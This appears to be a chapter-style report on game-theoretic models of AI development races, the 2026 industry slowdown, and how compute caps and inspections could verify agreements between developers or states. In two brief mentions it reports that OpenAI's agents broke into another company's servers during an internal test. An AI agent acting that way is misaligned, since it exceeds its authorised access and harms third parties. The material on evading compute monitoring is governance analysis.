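The firm skips the check, although society would be better off if it didn't. If the law made the firm pay for all the damage, its value without checking would fall to 4 and it would check. It would also check if customers paid an extra 3 for verified work, since that would raise its value with checking to 9. Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules of the first kind, and they also expect verification to become a competitive advantage as raw output gets cheaper. Their argument is theoretical, and it is mainly about firms that use AI, rather than developers racing to build it. Liability would do little to deter a developer who expects that losing the race would put it out of business, or that a disaster would leave no one able to sue.

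## How fear of losing control can make rivals slow down

If a developer loses control of a powerful AI system, the disaster may leave nobody able to sue, but it would harm the developer along with everyone else, including rivals that had been careful. Each developer therefore has some reason to want the others to slow down, and may find it worthwhile to slow down in return, even without a law or treaty.

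The prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B shows how this can happen. A got a payoff of 4 for hurrying alone, 3 if both took care, 1 if both hurried and 0 for taking care alone. Suppose the risk of a shared disaster lowers each developer's payoff by *x* on average when one of them hurries, and by a further *y* when both do.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | −*x*, 4 − *x* |
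| A hurries | 4 − *x*, −*x* | 1 − *x* − *y*, 1 − *x* − *y* |

If B takes care, A does better to take care too when *x* is above 1, because hurrying alone then brings less than 3. This makes the game a stag hunt. If B hurries, A loses *x* whatever it does, so A takes care only if *y*, the extra danger when a second party joins the race, is above 1. A shared danger can therefore give each party a reason to take care if the other does, but not to take care alone. Several models of AI races reach different conclusions largely because they assume different values of *y*.

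### Two states and a moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion. On this view, no state would stop, because each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

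In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Their paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute. That is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it doesn't affect whether the algebra is right.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Four variables decide what each should do:

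- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states. A *C* of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

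A state that wins after pausing never causes a catastrophe, while one that wins after racing is assumed to cause one with a probability of 15%. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where *e* ≈ 2.718. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning improve as much as if its capability were 0.15 higher.

In this example, two equally capable states compete with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If only one of them races, it wins 82% of the time. The table shows what one state can expect, calculated from the paper's formulas.

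| *C* | Both pause | Only this state races | Only this state pauses | Both race | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe harmony |

In the preemption world, each state races no matter what the other does. In the trust world, each wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt. In safe harmony, each pauses even if the other races. These two states are in the preemption world when *C* is below about 1.6, in the trust world when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in safe harmony when it is higher.

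The gap between 1.6 and 8.9 is wide because a state gains little safety by pausing alone. One racing state raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12%, and a second raises it only to 15%. The critics are therefore right about a one-sided moratorium over most of this range, though not about a mutual one.

In the trust world, greater fear also means that a state needs less trust in its rival before it pauses. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, but at *C* = 5 it needs to be only about 20% sure.

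In the fourth world, subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does better to pause, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard does better to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which justifies the risk. At this gap, the laggard joins the pause only when *C* is above about 3.6.

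Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the 1.6 threshold between evenly matched states to about 0.8, and the 8.9 threshold to 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 and the uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the first threshold also falls to about 0.8, but the second falls further, to 2.2. A state has less reason to sprint if it isn't confident that sprinting will decide the race.

### How far the moratorium result depends on its assumptions

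Roussel and colleagues defend their 15% figure with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Those surveys cover the risk from advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should be only the risk that racing adds to a careful approach. If that added risk were 5%, the first threshold for evenly matched states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, and the second would fall from 8.9 to 5.2. Both thresholds move because, in this model, racing adds less speed when it adds less risk.

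The model's treatment of pausing matters more. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and is certain to control it if it does. This is closer to perfectly careful development than to a prohibition, and it assumes engineers can solve the control problem given enough time. If they can't, a moratorium has to last, and neither state gets superintelligence. If each state valued a lasting ban no more than a safe loss, which is worth 0 when *W* = 1, racing alone would stay attractive until *C* reached about 5.7. That is probably too pessimistic, because most governments would prefer the present balance of power to defeat, but it shows how much the case for a moratorium depends on expecting a safe superintelligence at the end of it.

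Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see *C* as high. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up. This shows growing concern, but *C* measures how bad the disaster would be relative to the prize. A government also learns from the same warnings how powerful the technology may be, and if it doubles its estimates of both the disaster and the prize, *C* stays the same.

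### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

The states in that model choose once, whereas companies can change course every month and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down together without government intervention.

In the model, two firms each choose how fast their capabilities grow, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, level with the threshold.

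A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms avoid the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*. For firms that start level with the threshold and with initial profits of 1, joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) and joint racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the minimum λ is 0.1 per unit of time, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in each year of racing if the unit is a year.

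Comparing payoffs doesn't show that pacing is an equilibrium, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each gains by defecting. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same threshold is the lower limit for an equilibrium with pacing. Below it, either firm can break away and race. Because that firm is in front, it sets the level of danger and does at least as well as in a joint race, which is already better for it than pacing. Above the limit, a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race too, which leaves it worse off than if it had kept pacing.

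Racing stops being an equilibrium at the second cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. A leader that slows from speed 1 to *g* while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard while it stays ahead. When both firms slow, each also benefits from its rival's slower progress, so each gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

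The next table uses invented values (α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3), which put the cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.25.

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing |

Even where pacing is an equilibrium, it may come too late. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait lose growth and still face the risk. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would pause if safety work needed less than about a year to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race, though both would have chosen to pace had they started earlier.

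The model leaves out some things that favour restraint and others that work against it. In the model, the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and any concern for the public would make pacing easier. But both firms also know the exact safety threshold and the size of the hazard. Real developers disagree about both, so one might think it was pacing while its rival thought it was racing. With more than two firms, a single racer could also keep the whole industry above the threshold.

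### Safety research can help or hinder pacing

When the safety threshold rises faster, firms that pace give up less growth. In the example with a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04 and the other from 0.25 to 0.1. Racing would then no longer be an equilibrium for two firms facing a hazard of 0.15. Technical progress on control thus makes coordination easier, which is one way the control and governance problems are complements.

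If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the leader doesn't get as far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for the kinds of hazard they consider, the smaller sacrifice required for pacing outweighs this effect. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

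Safety progress can backfire when it reduces the hazard above the threshold without raising the threshold itself. Suppose researchers find an emergency measure that halves this hazard, from 0.15 to 0.075. Racing is then worth 5.7 to each firm, while pacing is still worth 5, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that had been pacing with no risk of disaster would start a race with about a 53% chance of disaster within ten years. If the firms were going to race anyway, the same measure would be a clear gain because it would halve the hazard they faced.

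### What rivals cannot see

Firms can match each other's restraint only if they can observe it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a model and when its rival sees it. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with pacing, then races forever. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival's later response won't remove.

With the invented values above and a hazard of 0.15, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 22 months. At a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about four months, which is not long for this industry. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, cites Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Because the values are invented, the two limits are not estimates of how long real developers could safely hide their progress, but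 they show that fairly small changes in the hazard can determine whether ordinary commercial secrecy is compatible with pacing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, information about rivals made a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. But the teams in that model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. When firms choose repeatedly, information lets them punish a rival that breaks away, which reduces what a firm can gain by breaking away. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the capability gap to favour a moratorium, but their game is also played only once. A repeated game is more realistic for companies that release models several times a year, though the 2013 result may apply again near the end of a race, when a firm expects no later rounds.

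OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks developers could use perplexity to coordinate a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so better models have lower scores. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. OpenAI published its past scores and asked others to do the same, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*. If companies also reported scores for unreleased models, rivals would learn of each other's progress with less delay. But the scores are comparable only on the same text, and they cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, so a company could still race in the later stages.

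### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic, concluding that a larger shared disaster does not deter a race. In the model, two players can each deploy AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first can expect π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other can expect −(1 − π)*D*. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

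Suppose *V* is 20, *I* is 8, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100. Leading is then worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and following is worth −20. A player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more by letting the rival deploy. If *D* rises to 200, the values fall to −32 and −40, so leading is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region widens as the disaster gets worse. In this example it runs from *V* = 10 to *V* = 35 when *D* is 100, and from 10 to 60 when *D* is 200.

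This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys, which would be worth 0 to both, better than −12. A player leads only because it expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the paper with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that players can sustain cooperation if misalignment would do enough harm. In Tan's game, the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default.

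If the rival is likely but not certain to deploy, *D* matters again. A player who waits loses 20 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, while a player who leads loses 12. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that the rival deploys is below 60%. This limit rises to 80% when *D* is 200, and to 96% when *D* is 1,000. Greater fear makes waiting worthwhile even with quite an untrustworthy rival, but never with one that is certain to deploy. Tan's result seems most relevant to the last weeks of a race, when a rival has a finished system and strong reasons to use it.

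Tan's second result, which is harder to overcome, is that players have an added motive to deploy when each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If each player thinks that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's with probability only 0.7, it expects an average loss of 30 from following instead of 20, because it believes the more careless player would be in charge. It should therefore deploy once it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will. With these beliefs, that threshold cannot rise above two-thirds, however large the disaster. Tan calls the added motive the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both players can reason this way at once, though at least one must be wrong to think it is the safer.

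Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and looks for ways to change those payoffs, such as guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. In the first example, with *D* = 100, a guaranteed share of about 42% would make the players wait until AGI was worth 60, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together. A profit-sharing clause like the one Bostrom suggested could therefore also reduce the risk of losing control.

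### People and language models in a race game

All these models assume that players calculate well. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared how language models and people play a simple race game. They had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play it, and took the human results from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han.

In each round, two players choose "safe" or "unsafe" development, and they see each other's choice only after both have chosen. Safe development brings one step of progress, while unsafe development brings one and a half and a higher payment for the round. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 but may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied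 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The comparison covers 420 sequences of play by the models, 60 for each, and 340 by people. These are the shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds, for people and six of the models:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
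| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied much more than any single model. A program that grouped similar sequences found eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. So a model whose average is close to the human average doesn't necessarily play like a person.

The models may not understand the game, either. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but their choices alone can't show that they weighed the risks.

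The results from human players are better evidence about fear. In a theoretical model of the game, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Domingos and Han compared people's play at those two levels, as they had planned in advance, and found no clear difference. People's choices were more closely associated with their opponent's choice in the previous round. This gives some support to the idea that players match each other's restraint, and less to the idea that they adjust closely to the size of a danger.

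In the experiment, only the winner can suffer a setback and the loser keeps what it earned, so the results can't show whether a shared disaster would restrain anyone. The game also rewards an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round game against a player who is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win, and even in the most dangerous version it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The expected payoff from making that choice is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. A company deciding whether to stop a training run faces different incentives, and it also has investors, lawyers and months to think.

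### The slowdown of 2026

By the summer of 2026, people in the industry were openly discussing restraint. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. By mid-September, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. On 19 August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the resulting lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

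On 12 September Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. By contrast, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes President Donald Trump's administration as encouraging the companies to police themselves.

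The second part of the essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also adopted a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

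UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this move should raise *g* and slow the firm. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

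Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. thezvi mentions that, in the same month, OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon received early praise. Release dates are only weak evidence of how fast research is moving, and METR's study of Anthropic is more direct. With access to internal data and interviews with staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

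At twice the old speed of progress, a six-week delay doesn't amount to pacing. Even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, the year would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old speed. The actual delay slowed progress less than that, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Safety work would have to move nearly twice as fast as before just to keep up.

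The events therefore fit the range in which the pacing and racing equilibria are both possible and companies are still trying to find out which one they are in. They don't match the pacing equilibrium, in which rivals move no faster than safety work for as long as they see each other doing the same. They don't match unrestrained racing either, because a company that expected every rival to use any opening would have little reason to give up six weeks. But almost any mixture of pauses and releases would fit the range where both equilibria are possible, so this isn't much of a test.

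The events also provide little evidence for or against the other two models. Roussel and colleagues describe governments, but it was companies that paused. Tan describes the final decision to deploy AGI, which nobody had yet faced. But Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster, will fail to slow the race. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident is slight evidence against this, though the company was releasing new models again by November.

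### Fear, law and money

Companies may also pause for reasons unrelated to a shared disaster. OpenAI had to find out why its agents had just broken into another company's servers, and any company in that position would worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers even if it had no rivals. These costs fall on the careless developer alone, so they work differently from *x* and *y* in the game between A and B. If hurrying costs a developer more than 1 in fines and lost business, it does better to take care even when its rival hurries. If such costs explain OpenAI's pause, the pause is evidence that liability, rather than a common danger, restrains developers.

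Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. But securing a model's weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed a share sale that raised $81 billion. A reputation for safety may also help to sell AI to cautious businesses. And a company that asks Congress to slow every frontier developer could be trying to escape a bad equilibrium or to burden its competitors, since the request would be the same either way.

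Some evidence weakens the more cynical explanations. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in a filing to investors on 26 October, so the decision came before both the share sale and the essay. Tech Trenches found the delay among the filing's risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something, though it notes that only Anthropic knows the original date.

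WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the rise doesn't show whether the company's fear was sincere. Index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement. A rise would also be consistent with sincere fear, since investors may think a careful company is worth more.

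A longer pause would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it did so while OpenAI and Google went on training, publicity would become a less plausible motive, because Anthropic would be giving up much of a lead that is rarely more than a few months. Rivals would still have only Anthropic's word for when the training started, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't reward restraint they can't see.

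## Checking an agreement between developers or states

Suppose OpenAI and Google had promised to match Anthropic's delay and start no large pretraining run before January 2027. Each of the three companies would want to know whether the other two were keeping the promise, because a firm that can hide its progress for long enough gains by racing in secret. Someone would have to define a large run, check whether any company had started one (verification), and decide what to do if one had. States that wanted to limit each other's AI projects would face the same tasks, but they would trust each other less and have more places to hide a project.

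### Choosing something to limit

People mainly want to limit the risk of losing control of a system, but no accepted test measures that risk, and the tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. An agreement therefore has to limit a proxy that inspectors can measure and that usually rises with the risk.

One rough measure of how dangerous a model might be is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, and a large run needs thousands of expensive chips, so outsiders have some chance of noticing. But compute is a poor guide to the danger of any single model, because a small model trained for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate.

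A limit on measured capabilities relates more directly to the danger. Rivals could agree, for example, not to build a model that completes more than a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. But the developer learns the result only after training, when thieves can already steal the model. A low score is also weak evidence, since the testers may not have found everything the model can do, and a developer that wants a low score has an incentive not to help them.

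Limits on deployment are the easiest to check, because customers notice when a company releases something. But these limits don't cover use inside the company. A ban on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

| Limit on | When a breach can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Better algorithms achieve more with the same compute |
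| Measured capabilities | After training | Tests may miss what a model can do |
| Deployment | At release | The developer can use the model internally |

An agreement can require models above a compute threshold to pass tests before their developers may release them. This saves inspectors from testing thousands of harmless models, but it makes the arrangement depend on the threshold, because nobody tests models below it.

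### A cap that has to keep falling

If rivals agree to use no more than 10^26 operations to train any model, that fixed cap will allow more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, the cap has to fall to 10^26/3², or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years to hold capability constant. If it falls to a sixth each year, the cap has to fall to 10^26/6², or about 2.8 × 10^24.

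The lower rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 per year. A rate of six is slightly above this range, but it is still worth considering because the data ends in 2023 and measures only how well models predict text. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about four.

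The uncertainty matters because the error compounds. If the parties lower the cap as though the rate were three when it is six, then after two years the cap permits models that would have taken 4 × 10^26 operations at the start, four times the agreed level. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap forbids anything above a quarter of that level. They could avoid guessing by retraining an old model with new methods every year and measuring how much less compute it takes, but the measurement would be right only if developers revealed their best methods.

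A lower cap is also harder to enforce. The next table shows how large a project has to be to reach the cap in 100 days. It assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in practice, and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Cap | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26, at the start | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 1.1 × 10^25, after two years at three times a year | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
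| 2.8 × 10^24, after two years at six times a year | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

The first project would need a large industrial site. The last could fit in an ordinary commercial building, and a cheater who spread the work over a year would need only about 220 chips. Newer chips would lower all these numbers. A compute cap is therefore most useful for gaining a few years, and it weakens as the parties come to depend on it.

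The cap also doesn't count compute that people spend after training. A model below the cap that is harmless in a short conversation might be harmful after working on a difficult problem for a week.

### What chips, power and buildings reveal

Advanced chips are easier to track than most parts of AI development because few companies can make them and each sale leaves a record. Inspectors could compare those records with the chips they find in declared data centres. Grid operators know how much electricity a site draws, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Together, these sources give a fair idea of how much computing a site can do.

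Measurements taken from outside a data center give a poor idea of what it is doing. The same 30,000 chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. Customers' demand tends to rise and fall through the day, while training draws power more steadily, but an operator can mix the two. Nothing visible from outside shows whether a company has found a better algorithm or is using an unreleased model for its own research. A power meter also can't show whether a model does what its developer intends.

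In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work whenever governments decide to. Much of their plan depends on monitoring compute. They think outsiders can probably see a good deal of frontier training now, while it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

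American export controls offer some evidence of how chips go missing from the records. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". New American rules also stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries. Such rentals show why knowing a chip's location isn't enough, since the chip can be in a declared data centre in one country while a customer in another decides what it calculates.

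Sales records from one manufacturer are also becoming a less complete record of the chips in use. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American export controls have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but they also give Chinese developers a reason to switch to chips that American officials can't count as easily. The controls may therefore make a later agreement harder to check, even as they help the United States stay ahead.

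Missing chips matter more as the cap falls. If a country has a million chips and inspectors know of 98% of them, 20,000 are unaccounted for. Those chips could not break the 10^26 FLOP cap in 100 days, but they could complete six secret runs of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, or 25 runs of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP each.

### Looking inside the data centre

Satellites can't show inspectors what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and that developers should keep records of every training run. An inspector could later pick a snapshot and ask the developer to show which run produced it and how much compute that run used.

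Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check *n* at random, they find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a million chips on the register, the chances are:

| Chips in the forbidden run | 100 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 3,200 | 27% | 96% |
| 800 | 8% | 55% |

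Ten times as many checks can thus make up for a much lower cap. But the calculation assumes that a snapshot from the forbidden run always reveals the violation, and that the chips are on the register, because random checks never find undeclared chips.

In 2025 several groups examined how close such methods were to being usable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, describes six layers of verification for projects with thousands of high-end chips. One layer is security features inside the chips, and two are separate devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each detected a breach half the time, together they would detect it seven times in eight.

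Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules this way, but some of the devices did not exist in 2025 or had not been seriously tested by people trying to break them. They conclude that states need significant progress in research and development before they can verify rules with confidence. Barnett and Scher's agenda, from the same year, supports this caution. Its roughly 400 open research questions include how governments could monitor even the compute they already know about.

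The layers that rely on people need less new technology. For example, a company can protect staff who report violations without waiting for a new chip. Such programmes would work less well where employees risk prison for speaking to foreign inspectors, as they probably do in many military projects. All six layers can at best show what a developer did. Judging whether the resulting system is under control still depends on the tests, which are uncertain.

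### Inspectors and penalties

Companies can invite inspectors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving could not have been made by counting chips. But invited inspectors see only what the company lets them see, and they can't inspect companies that haven't invited them. Governments can compel access within their own countries. To check another state's compliance, they need either a treaty that admits inspectors or intelligence services that gather information without permission.

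Inspectors will also make mistakes. Suppose they examine 100 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules. If they catch 90% of breaches and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant sites, they will raise nine correct alarms and four or five false ones. About a third of the accused sites would be compliant. Imposing sanctions after every alarm would be reckless, so a sensible agreement starts with questions and a closer inspection, and penalizes a site only if the suspicion remains.

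Even imperfect detection can deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, a developer that hurried alone got 4, while each got 3 if both took care and 1 if both hurried. Suppose B discovers A's breach in time with probability *d* and then hurries too. Cheating then brings A an expected 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. Keeping the agreement brings 3, so A does better to keep it if *d* exceeds one third, even without a court or fine.

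This result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the only side to hurry gets 10 instead of 4, *d* has to exceed 78%. The result also depends on cheating being detected in time. A company that takes two months to discover a rival's secret six-week head start can't recover those six weeks.

States might also enforce limits by sabotaging each other's projects, or threatening to. Barnett and Scher consider a world in which this threat keeps AI development slow. This arrangement needs less cooperation than a treaty, but projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals while still letting rival states see what is going on and interfere. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this world as high and the risk of losing control as medium, but rate both as low under an Off Switch followed by a halt. These ratings are their own judgments and assume that the Off Switch and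 halt work. Barnett and Scher admit that such a scheme would be hard to implement and isn't a complete strategy.

### Arrangements that existed in 2026

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It isn't legally enforceable. Rivals can learn from an audit of internal controls whether a company follows its own procedures, but those procedures may be much weaker than the rivals' own.

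Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed a more intrusive check, which was to embed outside evaluators in the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could check internal use, which limits on deployment don't cover. How much they help rivals trust each other depends on whether they may publish their findings without the host's permission, and on whether every serious competitor has them.

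The European Union's AI Act is legally binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

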